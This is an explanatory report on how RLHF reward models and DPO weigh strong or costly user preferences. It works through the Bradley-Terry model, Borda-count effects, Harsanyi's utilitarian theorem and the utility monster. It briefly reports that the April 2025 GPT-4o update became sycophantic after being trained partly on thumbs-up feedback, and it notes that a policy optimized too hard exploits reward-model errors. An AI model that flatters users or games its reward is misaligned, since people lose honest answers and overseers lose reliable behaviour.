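# Should AI reward models give extra weight to strong or costly preferences?

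## What is being asked, and how people's choices become a reward

A reward model is a program that takes a question and an answer and returns a number representing how good the answer is. Developers build it from a large record of people's choices between answers, then use it to train an AI system, usually a chatbot, towards answers with higher numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training a language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) associates this stage largely with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Other stages cover skills such as mathematics, where a program can check whether the answer is right.

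No program can check who is right about style. Some users want two lines and others want everything spelled out. If one model has to serve all of them, their choices have to be combined into one score per answer, and someone has to decide how much each person's choices count. One could count everyone equally. But some people care much more than others about which answer they get, and satisfying some preferences places a larger burden on everyone else. This report asks whether either difference should change how much a preference counts. Economists and political philosophers argued about versions of this question long before chatbots existed, mostly in cases involving money or public resources.

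### From a choice to a score

Standard RLHF has three steps. Developers first train a language model on example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of only continuing the text. Next, they ask people to compare answers, and they fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and the reward model's training set covered some 33,000 prompts. To limit costs, they had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each. Where several contractors judged the same comparison, they agreed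 about 73 percent of the time.

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, on which the chance that a person picks one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(person picks y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores split the choices evenly. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance of being chosen, and a difference of 2 gives it 88 percent. The difference is the logarithm of the odds, measured in logits, so 2 logits means odds of about 7 to 1 and 6 logits means about 400 to 1.

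The developers have the choices and want the scores, so training uses this formula in reverse to look for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the developers compute a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjust the reward model to reduce the average penalty. Suppose the reward model currently gives two answers scores of 1.5 and 0.5. If the person picked the first, the penalty is 0.31 and the adjustment moves the scores slightly further apart. If the person picked the second, the penalty is 1.31 and the adjustment moves the scores towards each other by nearly three times as much.

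The penalty takes into account which answer a person chose but not how strongly they preferred it. Some interfaces do collect the strength of a preference. Lambert describes an early eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, and notes that the developers still reduced the response to a binary signal before training. The penalty also includes no information about the person, so a choice by someone who barely cared enters the calculation in the same way as a choice by someone who could not have used the other answer.

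The predicted choices depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted choice the same. Choices can therefore show which of two answers is better for somebody and, if the assumption holds, by how much, but not how well off that person is to begin with.

In the last step the language model generates answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues had the system maximize

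r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π₀ the model it started from. The second term is a charge for drifting away from the starting point. The reward model is only an approximation, and a system free to chase its scores without limit ends up exploiting the errors in it. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization do away with the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly. They solve the same optimization problem, Lambert explains, so the question of whose choices count for how much carries over to them.

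So far, each answer has one score for everybody, but we could also fit the same formula to a single user's choices. The *gap* between two answers is then the difference between that user's two scores, in logits. Strictly speaking, the gap describes how reliably she picks one answer over the other, and reading it as how much better that answer is for her takes a further assumption. We can grant that assumption for now, because people would disagree about what to do with strong preferences even if everyone knew exactly how strong they were.

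### Intense and expensive

A preference is intense if its gap is large, meaning that the person gains or loses a lot depending on which answer comes back. It is expensive if satisfying it takes more than the usual amount from other people or from shared resources. A preference can have one of these properties without the other. A user may care enormously that the model spells her name correctly, which takes nothing from anyone else. Another may mildly like getting a ten-page report in reply to every query, which uses a lot of computing power and which he would hardly miss.

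Philosophers illustrate strong preferences with the utility monster and costly ones with the person who has expensive tastes. Robert Nozick's utility monster gains so much from resources that a policy of maximizing total welfare would give it everything. The person with expensive tastes needs champagne to be as content as other people are with beer. The two are easy to confuse, perhaps because both seem to ask for more than an equal share, but the monster gets far more welfare than most people from the same resources, while the champagne drinker gets far less.

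In a blog post, *Expensive Tastes and Utility Monsters*, Studebaker (2013) imagines dividing 120 units of resources between himself and his brother. He gets 1.5 units of welfare from each unit, and his brother, who has expensive tastes, gets 0.75. Equalizing welfare favours the brother, who must get 80 units to Studebaker's 40 for each to have a welfare of 60. Maximizing total welfare favours Studebaker, the utility monster, who gets all 120 units, for a total of 180. Studebaker acknowledges that he assumes fixed conversion rates. If each further unit added less welfare than the one before, maximizing the total would normally mean stopping well short of giving one brother everything, though it would still favour the more efficient one.

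A person who wants to give extra weight to "strong or costly" preferences might have two different aims, and these may conflict.

One is to change the weight of a preference in the objective, the quantity that training maximizes. A traditional formula for serving many people, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out in order to criticize it, adds up individual utilities with fixed weights:

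U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

"Extra weight" is ambiguous even here. If every w is 1 and the utilities are not rescaled, an intense preference already moves the total more than a mild one, although nobody has received a special weight. If the developers first rescale each user's utilities to the same range, that advantage disappears. "Extra" therefore needs a baseline, and the natural one is one person, one vote.

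The other is to compensate someone for a shortfall. If a person is found to be worse off than she should be, the question is whether other people owe her a remedy. The remedy need not change the objective, since a developer could build her a separate mode or charge her less. A large gap doesn't establish a shortfall. The scores have no fixed zero, so a gap of 6 might take one user from frustrated to content and another from content to delighted, and their choices would look the same. Someone can therefore have a strong case for extra weight and no case for compensation, or the reverse.

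### A hundred users and two answers

Suppose 100 users share one model, and the model can answer a common type of question with either a short answer, A, or a long descriptive one, B. Sixty users prefer A with a gap of 2, and forty prefer B with a gap of 6. If asked repeatedly, each of the 60 would pick A about 88 percent of the time, and each of the 40 would pick B about 399 times out of 400. For now, the model has to treat everyone alike.

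Suppose too that these preferences are private, meaning that each user cares only about the answers he or she receives. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of a course text on learning from preferences, contrasts private preferences with "nosy" ones, such as the wish that nobody see instructions for building a bomb. Nosy preferences can be very intense, but the example leaves them out because they raise separate problems about liberty and safety.

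The preference of the 40 is clearly intense, but whether it is expensive depends on how cost is measured. B is costlier in the sense that it leaves 60 people without the answer they wanted, while A leaves 40, and long answers take more computation to produce and more time to read. But one could also measure the cost to others by how much each of them loses, which would make the gaps part of the cost. Whether to include them is part of what people disagree about.

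The numbers leave out how the 40 came to want long answers. Take three histories.

- They are blind and use screen readers, software that speaks the text on a screen aloud. A terse answer that leans on a table or a diagram is of little use to them unless words describe what it contains.
- They set out to acquire the taste. They could have gone on enjoying short answers perfectly well, but they liked the idea of being people who appreciate elaborate prose, and they practised until the short ones felt thin.
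- They grew up with it. In their families and schools a full explanation was a mark of respect and a clipped one was rude. They never chose this, but they endorse it on reflection and would not take a pill to be rid of it.

Each history would produce the same 40 sets of choices and the same gap of 6. Many people will still feel that the screen-reader users have a better claim than the connoisseurs. Philosophers writing on the subject rely heavily on this sort of reaction. According to *Choosing Expensive Tastes* (2006), much of the argument over whether such tastes should be treated differently concerns whether people choose to have them. The upbringing case is difficult for anyone who wants to sort preferences by choice alone, because those 40 users didn't choose their taste but don't regard it as a misfortune.

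There are four competing views of what developers should do. The first is that they should count intensity in full, using the actual size of every user's gap wherever the preference came from. The second is that people who identify with an expensive preference should bear the consequences themselves, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued. The third, held by followers of G. A. Cohen, who disagreed with Dworkin, is that others should compensate people for burdens that result from bad luck, but not for those they bring on themselves. The fourth is that every user should have equal influence on the model, however much they care. Developers can't stay neutral, since some rule has to turn 100 sets of choices into one score, and the choice of rule is, in the words of Stanford's text, "itself a value judgment".

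### Whose preferences these are

Much real training data comes from people who, unlike the users in the example, are not stating their own preferences. Lambert reports that professional workforces generate the preference data for the most popular language models, and these workers follow instructions. The InstructGPT contractors had detailed written guidance and a chat room where the researchers settled hard cases. Their job was to infer what the author of the prompt wanted, so a contractor who strongly disliked bullet points was supposed to ignore that dislike. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same contractor could therefore have reversed a judgment between stages even if her own preferences had not changed.

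Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that such labels are typically not the raters' preferences as end users. They call them "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, such as how well an answer follows the instructions or how harmful it is. A rater who is certain that one answer is more harmful than another may make the same choice every time, and so show a large gap, while having nothing at stake. The gap measures her confidence, or perhaps just how obvious the case was. It would be a mistake to give her choice more weight on the ground that she has more to lose.

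One intermediate case is a text that disproportionately affects a minority group. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that developers may then want to give more weight to labels from that group's members. The reason could be that the members have more to lose, or that they know more about the harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept both as possible grounds for giving the most affected people more say. Only the first reason involves intense preferences, since expertise would be a reason for extra weight even if the members did not care much.

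Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right way to combine labels depends on whether raters are extending the designers' own judgment, supplying evidence about some fact, or exercising authority as representatives of the wider population. If they are standing in for the designers, it matters whether they applied the designers' standard correctly, but not how strongly they feel. If they are supplying evidence, the sensible reason to give some raters extra weight is a record of accuracy. The dispute over the 60 and the 40 arises only when raters have some authority to say what the model should do for people like them. Coyne recommends that developers split annotation into separable dimensions and treat each according to its role. Developers might, for example, treat factual accuracy as a question of evidence and answer length as a matter for users to decide.

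Feedback from users is closer to a claim on their own behalf. Many products ask users to give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or to choose between two answers. Companies sometimes use the results only to compare models, not to train them. But OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has said that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. The company's early assessment was that this was one of several changes that may together have made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A thumbs-up records a user's own approval of one answer at one moment, which may differ from what is good for her.

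Public consultations can also gather people's views. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention collective constitutional AI, in which members of the public contribute to the written principles that guide training. Participants speak for themselves and are not given a rating manual. However, they express views on rules for how the model should treat everyone, so a user who votes for "give full descriptions when asked" has not yet said how much answer B is worth to her.

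## What standard reward training does with strong preferences

Developers who train a reward model in the usual way settle how much a strong preference counts, though probably few of them think of it as a decision. They pool everyone's comparisons and find the scores that best fit the pool. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), every training objective of this kind implicitly defines a collective decision rule. We can work out by hand what that rule does in the 60/40 example.

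The 60 users with a gap of 2 pick the short answer, A, in 88.1 percent of comparisons, and the 40 with a gap of 6 in favour of the long answer, B, pick A in only 0.2 percent. If everyone supplies the same number of comparisons, A wins this share of them:

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.002 ≈ 0.53

The training data leaves out who made each choice, so the reward model can fit only the share of choices that went to A, which is 53 percent. The average penalty is lowest when the model's predicted chance of picking A equals that share. This happens when A's score is about 0.12 higher than the other option's.

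Now average the users' own gaps instead, which gives the difference in average utility:

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2

On this measure B is ahead by 1.2, which is ten times the margin and in the other direction.

The effect of a 0.12 lead on the chatbot depends on β, the size of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. The trained model then gives A 53 percent of the time with β at 1, about 76 percent with β at 0.1, and over 99 percent with β at 0.02. With β at 0.02, the 40 would almost never get a long answer, because A won 53 percent of the comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that strong optimization can magnify small aggregation errors in this way.

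### Why a large gap counts for little more than a vote

The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Raising a user's gap from 0 to 2 changes her choices a lot, but raising it from 6 to 8 barely changes them, since she was already picking her favourite nearly every time. Her net votes are her choices for her favourite minus her choices against it.

| Gap | How often she picks her favourite | Net votes per 100 comparisons |
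|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 24 |
| 1 | 73% | 46 |
| 2 | 88% | 76 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 99.5 |
| 60 | practically always | 100 |

If each user makes 100 comparisons, the 60 users cast about 4,570 net votes in total and the 40 cast about 3,980. The 40 have a gap three times as large, but each has only 31 percent more influence. If their gap rose from 6 to 60, A's lead would fall from 0.118 to 0.114.

If each person had exactly one vote, the 60 to 40 split would put A ahead by 0.41. The actual lead is smaller because people with mild preferences choose less reliably. The 60 people who prefer A still pick B in about one comparison in eight, and those choices count toward B. If their gap fell below about 1.6, B would win. So differences in intensity affect the result when preferences are mild, but have almost no effect once preferences are strong.

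*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two cases. In one, the better answer corrects an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, it replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. People would pick the better answer nearly 100 percent of the time in both cases, so the gaps fitted from the curve would be about the same. Whitfill and Slocum consider a single developer weighing one prompt against another, but the same difficulty arises in weighing one user against another. They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for a given pair of answers, so developers could not observe the percentages anyway.

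*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the flattening as a weight on each person. It assumes that the differences between answers follow a normal distribution and that each user's utility is a weighted sum of the answers' features. Pooled training then recovers an average of the users' preferences, with each user weighted by the typical variance of her choices. Someone who splits her choices 88 to 12 has a variance of 0.105, while someone who almost never wavers has a variance near zero.

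Aouad and colleagues conclude that, in the limit, training ignores the people who care most. That conclusion seems to me too strong for their formula, or at least for the normal case it covers.

The weight shrinks as a preference grows, but it multiplies that preference, and the product levels off at a ceiling instead of falling to zero. The 40 count in the pooled result, but for no more than one vote each.

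### Several answers and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when a question has more than two possible answers, as most do, pooled training ranks them by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to another answer from the same set.

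Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the penalty is at its minimum, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average win rate. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so of any two answers, the one with the higher actual average win rate must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models meet neither condition, so they follow the Borda count only approximately.

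Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if users always pick the answer they prefer, strength of preference can affect the result only by changing an answer's place in somebody's ranking. An answer's Borda count is then its average percentile in the users' rankings of all the answers. A user who finds the top answer indispensable and a user who finds it slightly nicer than the rest both give it the top percentile.

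The main example is a company's chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the company trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most students gain slightly from this, but low-income students lose a great deal because they rely on the chatbot to find out how they can afford college.

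In this example, a student's income affects her choices but is not an input to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information "hidden context". If the reward model had income as an input, it could score the grant information high for some students and low for others. That would help only if the assistant also knew each student's income. Otherwise it would need one policy for everyone, and someone would still have to decide whether a large benefit to a few outweighs a small nuisance to many.

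Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking and the average-utility ranking agree if users vary around the average in the same way for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. The grant information doesn't meet this condition, because students differ much more over it than over ordinary advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous", and they don't treat every departure from average utility as a fault.

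According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that fewer people strongly support. This can be good when the alternative is a polarizing answer, but critics complain that it rewards blandness. Halpern and colleagues also note that many prominent developers collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority choice. The resulting scores follow the Copeland rule instead, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. In the 60/40 example, with enough people judging each comparison, A would win almost every time, so keeping only the majority choice would turn a 53 percent share into near unanimity before training began.

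### The same problem without a reward model

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) explains why direct preference optimization (DPO) does not maximize the average of users' rewards either. The derivation of DPO treats the choices as if they came from one person. This holds for a mixed population only if the average of everyone's choice probabilities equals the choice probability of someone with the average reward gap. In the 60/40 example, the average probability of choosing A is 53 percent, but someone with the average gap of 1.2 in favour of B would pick A only 23 percent of the time.

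Shirali and colleagues show that DPO follows the Borda count too. In their example, three equally large groups of users prefer summaries of different lengths. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the other two at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium. But medium wins 50.3 percent of its comparisons with each of the other lengths, so DPO favours a length that nobody strongly wants.

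The ranking also depends on which answers developers show people. In another of their examples, the order of two answers reverses when the share of a third answer in the comparisons rises from 2 to 4 percent. Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 19 Pew Research Center surveys, using rewards they estimated from the responses. Changing the mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking on 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top answer on 136. Ranking by average utility avoids this problem, because an answer's average utility doesn't depend on the other answers shown.

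### What pooled comparisons cannot reveal

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not solve the problem. A second population of 100 users who all prefer A with a gap of 0.12 would also pick A in 53 percent of comparisons, so its pooled data would look the same as the data from the 60 and the 40. But A is better on average for this second population, while B is better on average for the original one. No method that uses only the pooled choices can get both right. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this result for users who always pick what they prefer, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to users whose choices are partly random.

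The two populations differ in how consistently each person chooses. If we showed every user the same pair twice, their two choices would match about half the time in the uniform population and 87 percent of the time among the 60 and the 40. Shirali and colleagues use this kind of information to correct DPO. They collect two comparisons from each person and train a model to predict the two choices jointly. They use its predictions to estimate how much users' gaps vary, then add a term for that variation to the training formula. The correction is only approximate, but in a small simulation it moved the trained model towards the answers with the highest average reward.

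Developers can recover the average preference exactly, at least in theory, if they have judgments of the same pair from each type of user. Suppose one user from the 60 and one from the 40 judge the same pair. They usually disagree, but when they agree, they choose B about 55 times as often as A, because the user who mildly prefers A is much more likely to choose against that preference than the user who strongly prefers B. The natural logarithm of 55 is about 4, which is the difference between their gaps of 6 and 2. Shirali and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training only on choices that all three types shared raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 percent.

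The method is wasteful because it discards every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any direct method that reliably finds the best model must also discard these comparisons. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more computation. Developers would also have to assume that a score gap of 2 means the same for every type.

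### Changing the penalty

Aouad and colleagues propose a fix, the sign estimator, that doesn't require knowing who made which choice. It replaces the logistic penalty with a count of the comparisons in which the rejected answer scores higher. If users' preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, the answer with the higher average utility in any pair wins more than half of the comparisons. Scores that match the majority choice on every pair will then rank the answers by average utility. A raw count has no slope for a training algorithm to follow, so in practice they use a smooth approximation and bring it closer to the count as training proceeds.

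Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. Each was a profile that other researchers had built from a real person's answers to about 500 questions. They gave each profile to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked how likely that person was to prefer one answer over another. They then fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average of these functions as the truth. Standard training disagreed with this average on about 12 percent of pairs of answers, and the sign estimator on 8 percent. The simulated preferences were not symmetric, so the estimator can help even when its central assumption fails. But a language model predicted what people would choose, and no real person judged the answers.

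The sign estimator would not change the result of the 60/40 example. Measured from the average, the 60 lean 3.2 towards A and the 40 lean 4.8 towards B, so preferences are not symmetric around the average. A wins 53 percent of comparisons, so ranking A first contradicts fewer of them than ranking B first. The result would also stay the same in an example that Aouad and colleagues use to criticize standard training, in which 70 percent of users have a gap of 1 and the other 30 percent have a much larger gap in the opposite direction. The majority's option wins just over half of the comparisons however strongly the minority feels. The estimator may reduce errors across a large set of answers, but it cannot help an intense minority on a single pair.

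### Whoever labels more counts for more

The calculations so far gave every user the same number of comparisons. Real developers rarely have such even data, and Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They prove that pooled training has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery over labelers, the people whose comparisons go into the training data. For each query, the lottery draws one labeler at random and gives the answer that labeler picks.

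In the 60/40 example, the lottery would give A 53 percent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a coin toss between the two answers. On that measure, each of the 60 gains about 0.06 and each of the 40 loses about 0.18, so the average user does slightly worse than with a coin toss. Always giving B would give the average user a gain of 0.6.

The result assumes that the training queries have the same mix as the queries in use, that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a fixed set of features, and that the model gives each answer as often as its scores predict people would choose it. If a developer sets β low, the last assumption fails and the model gives A nearly every time.

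Wojtowicz and colleagues also examined real choices that 2,387 people made between chatbot answers. They estimated each person's preferences and calculated the effects of several training rules. Pooled training left some people worse off than random answers would have. The rule that maximized average utility also left some people worse off than random answers, so counting intensity in full would not have protected everyone.

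The lottery draws each labeler in proportion to the number of comparisons she supplied. If each of the 40 supplied 15 percent more comparisons than each of the 60, B would lead. If they supplied twice as many, B would lead by 0.49. Tripling a gap from 2 to 6 therefore gives a user less additional influence than labeling a third more comparisons. Influence can also vary by subject, since someone who labels only medical questions affects only those answers, except where the model generalizes to other topics.

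Strong preferences could still count for more if people who care a lot about an answer are more willing to click a feedback button. But people also give more feedback because they have spare time, use the product heavily or are paid to label. Blind users would give less if the button were hard to reach with a screen reader, however strongly they felt. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that developers already set how much weight different people get by choosing who enters the labelling pool.

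### Thumbs as a reward signal

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The relative weighting of these signals shapes the model's behaviour. A developer who combines signals in this way chooses how much user approval counts relative to the other signals. Within the approval signal, each user's influence depends on how often they click.

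OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The company believed the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its pre-release tests had not caught the problem. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and the company released the update even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

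In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. That would change which of a user's reactions count, but it would not settle how to weigh one user against another. OpenAI did not disclose in either post how much weight the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had carried or which users had supplied them, so we cannot tell from the episode whether people with strong preferences gained or lost. The company acknowledged that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that a single default could not capture every preference.

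## The case for counting intensity in full

Standard training gives each of the 40 at most about one vote, however much she cares. Utilitarians would use the full size of her gap, because they think the best answer is the one that does people the most good in total. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took for granted that benefits to different people should be added up. The economist John Harsanyi supplied the missing argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

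### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi measured utility by people's attitudes to gambles. Suppose a user is indifferent between a decent answer and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of a perfect answer and a 30 percent chance of a useless one. If we set the utility of the useless answer at 0 and the perfect one at 1, the decent answer has a utility of 0.7.

Such numbers describe her preferences only if she meets the conditions of expected utility theory. She must be able to rank any two gambles, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. If she prefers one gamble to another, she must still prefer it when both are mixed with the same chance of the same third outcome. And no outcome can be so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

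The theorem has three premises, which Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states roughly as follows.

- Each person's ranking of gambles meets these conditions.
- The overall ranking, which orders gambles by how good they are all things considered, meets them too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

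Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why with an example of two people and some fruit, and the same argument works with chatbot answers. Suppose Ann and Bob are the only users. A decent answer has a utility of 0.7 for Ann and 0.4 for Bob. The overall scale runs from 0, when both get useless answers, to 1, when both get perfect ones.

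Suppose one coin toss gives both Ann and Bob a decent answer on heads and a useless one on tails. Another gives a decent answer to Ann alone on heads and to Bob alone on tails. Each person has an even chance of a decent answer in either toss, so by the third premise the two tosses are equally good. A decent answer for both must therefore be worth exactly as much as a decent answer for Ann alone plus a decent answer for Bob alone.

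For Ann, a decent answer is as good as a 70 percent chance of a perfect one. If a perfect answer for Ann alone has an overall value of w₁, a decent answer for her alone is worth 0.7w₁. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so the overall value of two decent answers is

0.7w₁ + 0.4w₂

People who care about equality can object to the comparison of the coin tosses, because Ann and Bob always fare alike in the first, while in the second one of them always gets the useless answer. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality in itself has a principled reason to reject the third premise. Other critics doubt that the overall ranking should meet the conditions of expected utility theory. A weighted sum can never rank a lottery between A and B above always giving whichever has the higher total, even though a lottery would give everyone a chance.

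The proof also assumes that Ann and Bob can receive different answers, which is impossible if the model has to treat everyone alike. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this assumption is harmless because an ethical theory can consider situations that are merely possible. Without it, the proof still yields a weighted sum, but more than one set of weights may fit.

### Where equal weights come from

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If each of the 40 had less than half the weight of each of the 60, A would win, and all three premises would still hold. Developers could also choose weights that made everyone's gap the same size. With only two answers, this amounts to one vote each. So a person can accept the theorem and still refuse to count intensity in full. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi to justify using weighted sums in alignment, but they also leave the weights open.

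Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. If you had to choose between A and B with an equal chance of turning out to be any of the 100 users, you would have a 60 percent chance of gaining 2 from A and a 40 percent chance of gaining 6 from B. The expected gain is 1.2 from A and 2.4 from B, so you would choose B. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi adds that you must judge each position by the tastes of the person who occupies it. If you hate long answers, you still have to consider what A would be like for somebody who loves them.

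Harsanyi thought that judging impartially meant choosing as if you had an equal chance of being anyone. As *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out, he saw no need for a separate assumption of equality, because the equal chances already lead the chooser to maximize average utility. They do so only if the chooser can measure everyone's gains on one scale, which is difficult.

The philosopher John Rawls agreed that people should choose principles without knowing who they will be, but thought they would choose to protect whoever ended up worst off. Applying that rule requires knowing how well off each user is, which we can't infer from preference gaps.

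The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different problem. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, so they reflect attitudes to risk as well as amounts of well-being. For example, someone whose utility is the square root of her well-being would prefer 5 units of well-being for certain to an even chance of 10 or nothing. If everyone's utility takes this form, the sum of utilities is higher when two people have 5 units each than when one has 10 and the other has none, although total well-being is the same. The theorem would then support giving priority to people who are worse off, rather than utilitarianism.

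Greaves replies that words like "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory supplied one. If so, Harsanyi was free to define them so that total utility is total well-being. This may rescue his claim to have defended utilitarianism, but developers would still have to show that a gap of 6 in someone's choices between answers, which involve no gambles, corresponds to three times the utility of a gap of 2.

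### One sum for all three histories

With equal weights, B wins by 1.2 per user, whether the 40 are blind, taught themselves to love elaborate prose, or grew up with it.

Costly preferences need no separate rule either, because the sum already includes what other people lose when a preference is satisfied. Here, that loss is the 2 points that each of the 60 gives up under B. If long answers also slowed the service for everyone, the developers would subtract that loss too, and B would stay ahead unless the average user lost more than 1.2 points from the delay.

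Utilitarians consider it a strength that their view ignores how people came to have their preferences. Choosing between A and B can affect only what happens to people from now on. If a connoisseur and a blind user would both lose 6 by getting A, someone who cared about both of them would have no obvious reason to care less about the connoisseur's loss. Harsanyi's impartial chooser might turn out to be either of them, and a short answer would be equally bad for her in both cases. Developers would also not have to decide which users are responsible for their tastes. They would probably decide badly, and users might find the questions insulting.

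How someone acquired a taste can still matter to a utilitarian, because it may help predict what happens later. If she acquired it on purpose, she may lose it more easily, and then her gap today overstates what she would suffer over a year of short answers. And if rewarding connoisseurs led other people to cultivate demanding tastes, the extra burden would count against B. But a utilitarian who expected neither effect would treat the three groups alike.

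Many people feel that the blind users have the better claim. A utilitarian might explain this by saying that, in real life, someone who cannot use an answer usually loses much more than someone who finds it a little thin, so people may be unable to imagine the two losses as equal, as the example requires. That seems plausible, but a person who understood that the losses were equal might still think that the blind users had been unlucky and the connoisseurs had not, and the sum does not include that difference.

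### The utility monster

The best-known objection to counting intensity in full comes from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined beings who get "enormously greater gains in utility from any sacrifice of others than these others lose". Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to such a being, which he found unacceptable.

The passage appears in a discussion of animals, where Nozick was considering the idea that people may use animals whenever the total benefit is large enough, but may not use one another this way. If humans were the monsters, always gaining more from an animal's death than the animal lost, the idea would permit almost any killing, and Nozick thought it made animals too subordinate.

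Suppose 99 of 100 users prefer A to B with a gap of 2, and the other prefers B with a gap of 199. The 99 would lose a total of 198 if the model gave B, so the one user outweighs them when intensity counts in full. Standard training would give that user only about one vote, so the model would give A.

The case of the single user differs only in degree from the case of the 40. If everyone else has a gap of 2, B wins only if each of 40 supporters has a gap above 3, each of 10 has one above 18, or a lone supporter has one above 198. Anyone who approves of the 40 winning with a gap of 6 but objects to the single user winning has to explain what changes as the group shrinks and the required gap grows.

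One reply is that real people don't differ this much. Harsanyi thought it was bad inductive reasoning to assume that one person has a greater capacity for satisfaction than another when the two show no observable difference. Boredom and tolerance also wear down most pleasures, so it's unlikely that anyone would gain a hundred times as much as other people from everything. But ratios that large are ordinary on a single question. If 99 users barely notice the format of an answer and have a gap of 0.05 each, one blind user with a gap of 5 outweighs them. This seems to favour the utilitarian view, because the 99 give up almost nothing. Nozick's monster is disturbing because other people lose things that matter to them and he wins every time.

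Diminishing returns help with the second of these features, as long as what is being shared can be divided. Suppose each user's benefit grows with the square root of the resources he receives, and one user gets ten times as much benefit as any of the other 99 from the same amount. The total benefit is highest when he has about half of the resources and each of the others has about 0.5 percent. The others do much better than they would with a monster who never tired of more, but they still get only half of an equal share. A single choice between A and B can't be divided, so diminishing returns cannot protect the 99 in that case.

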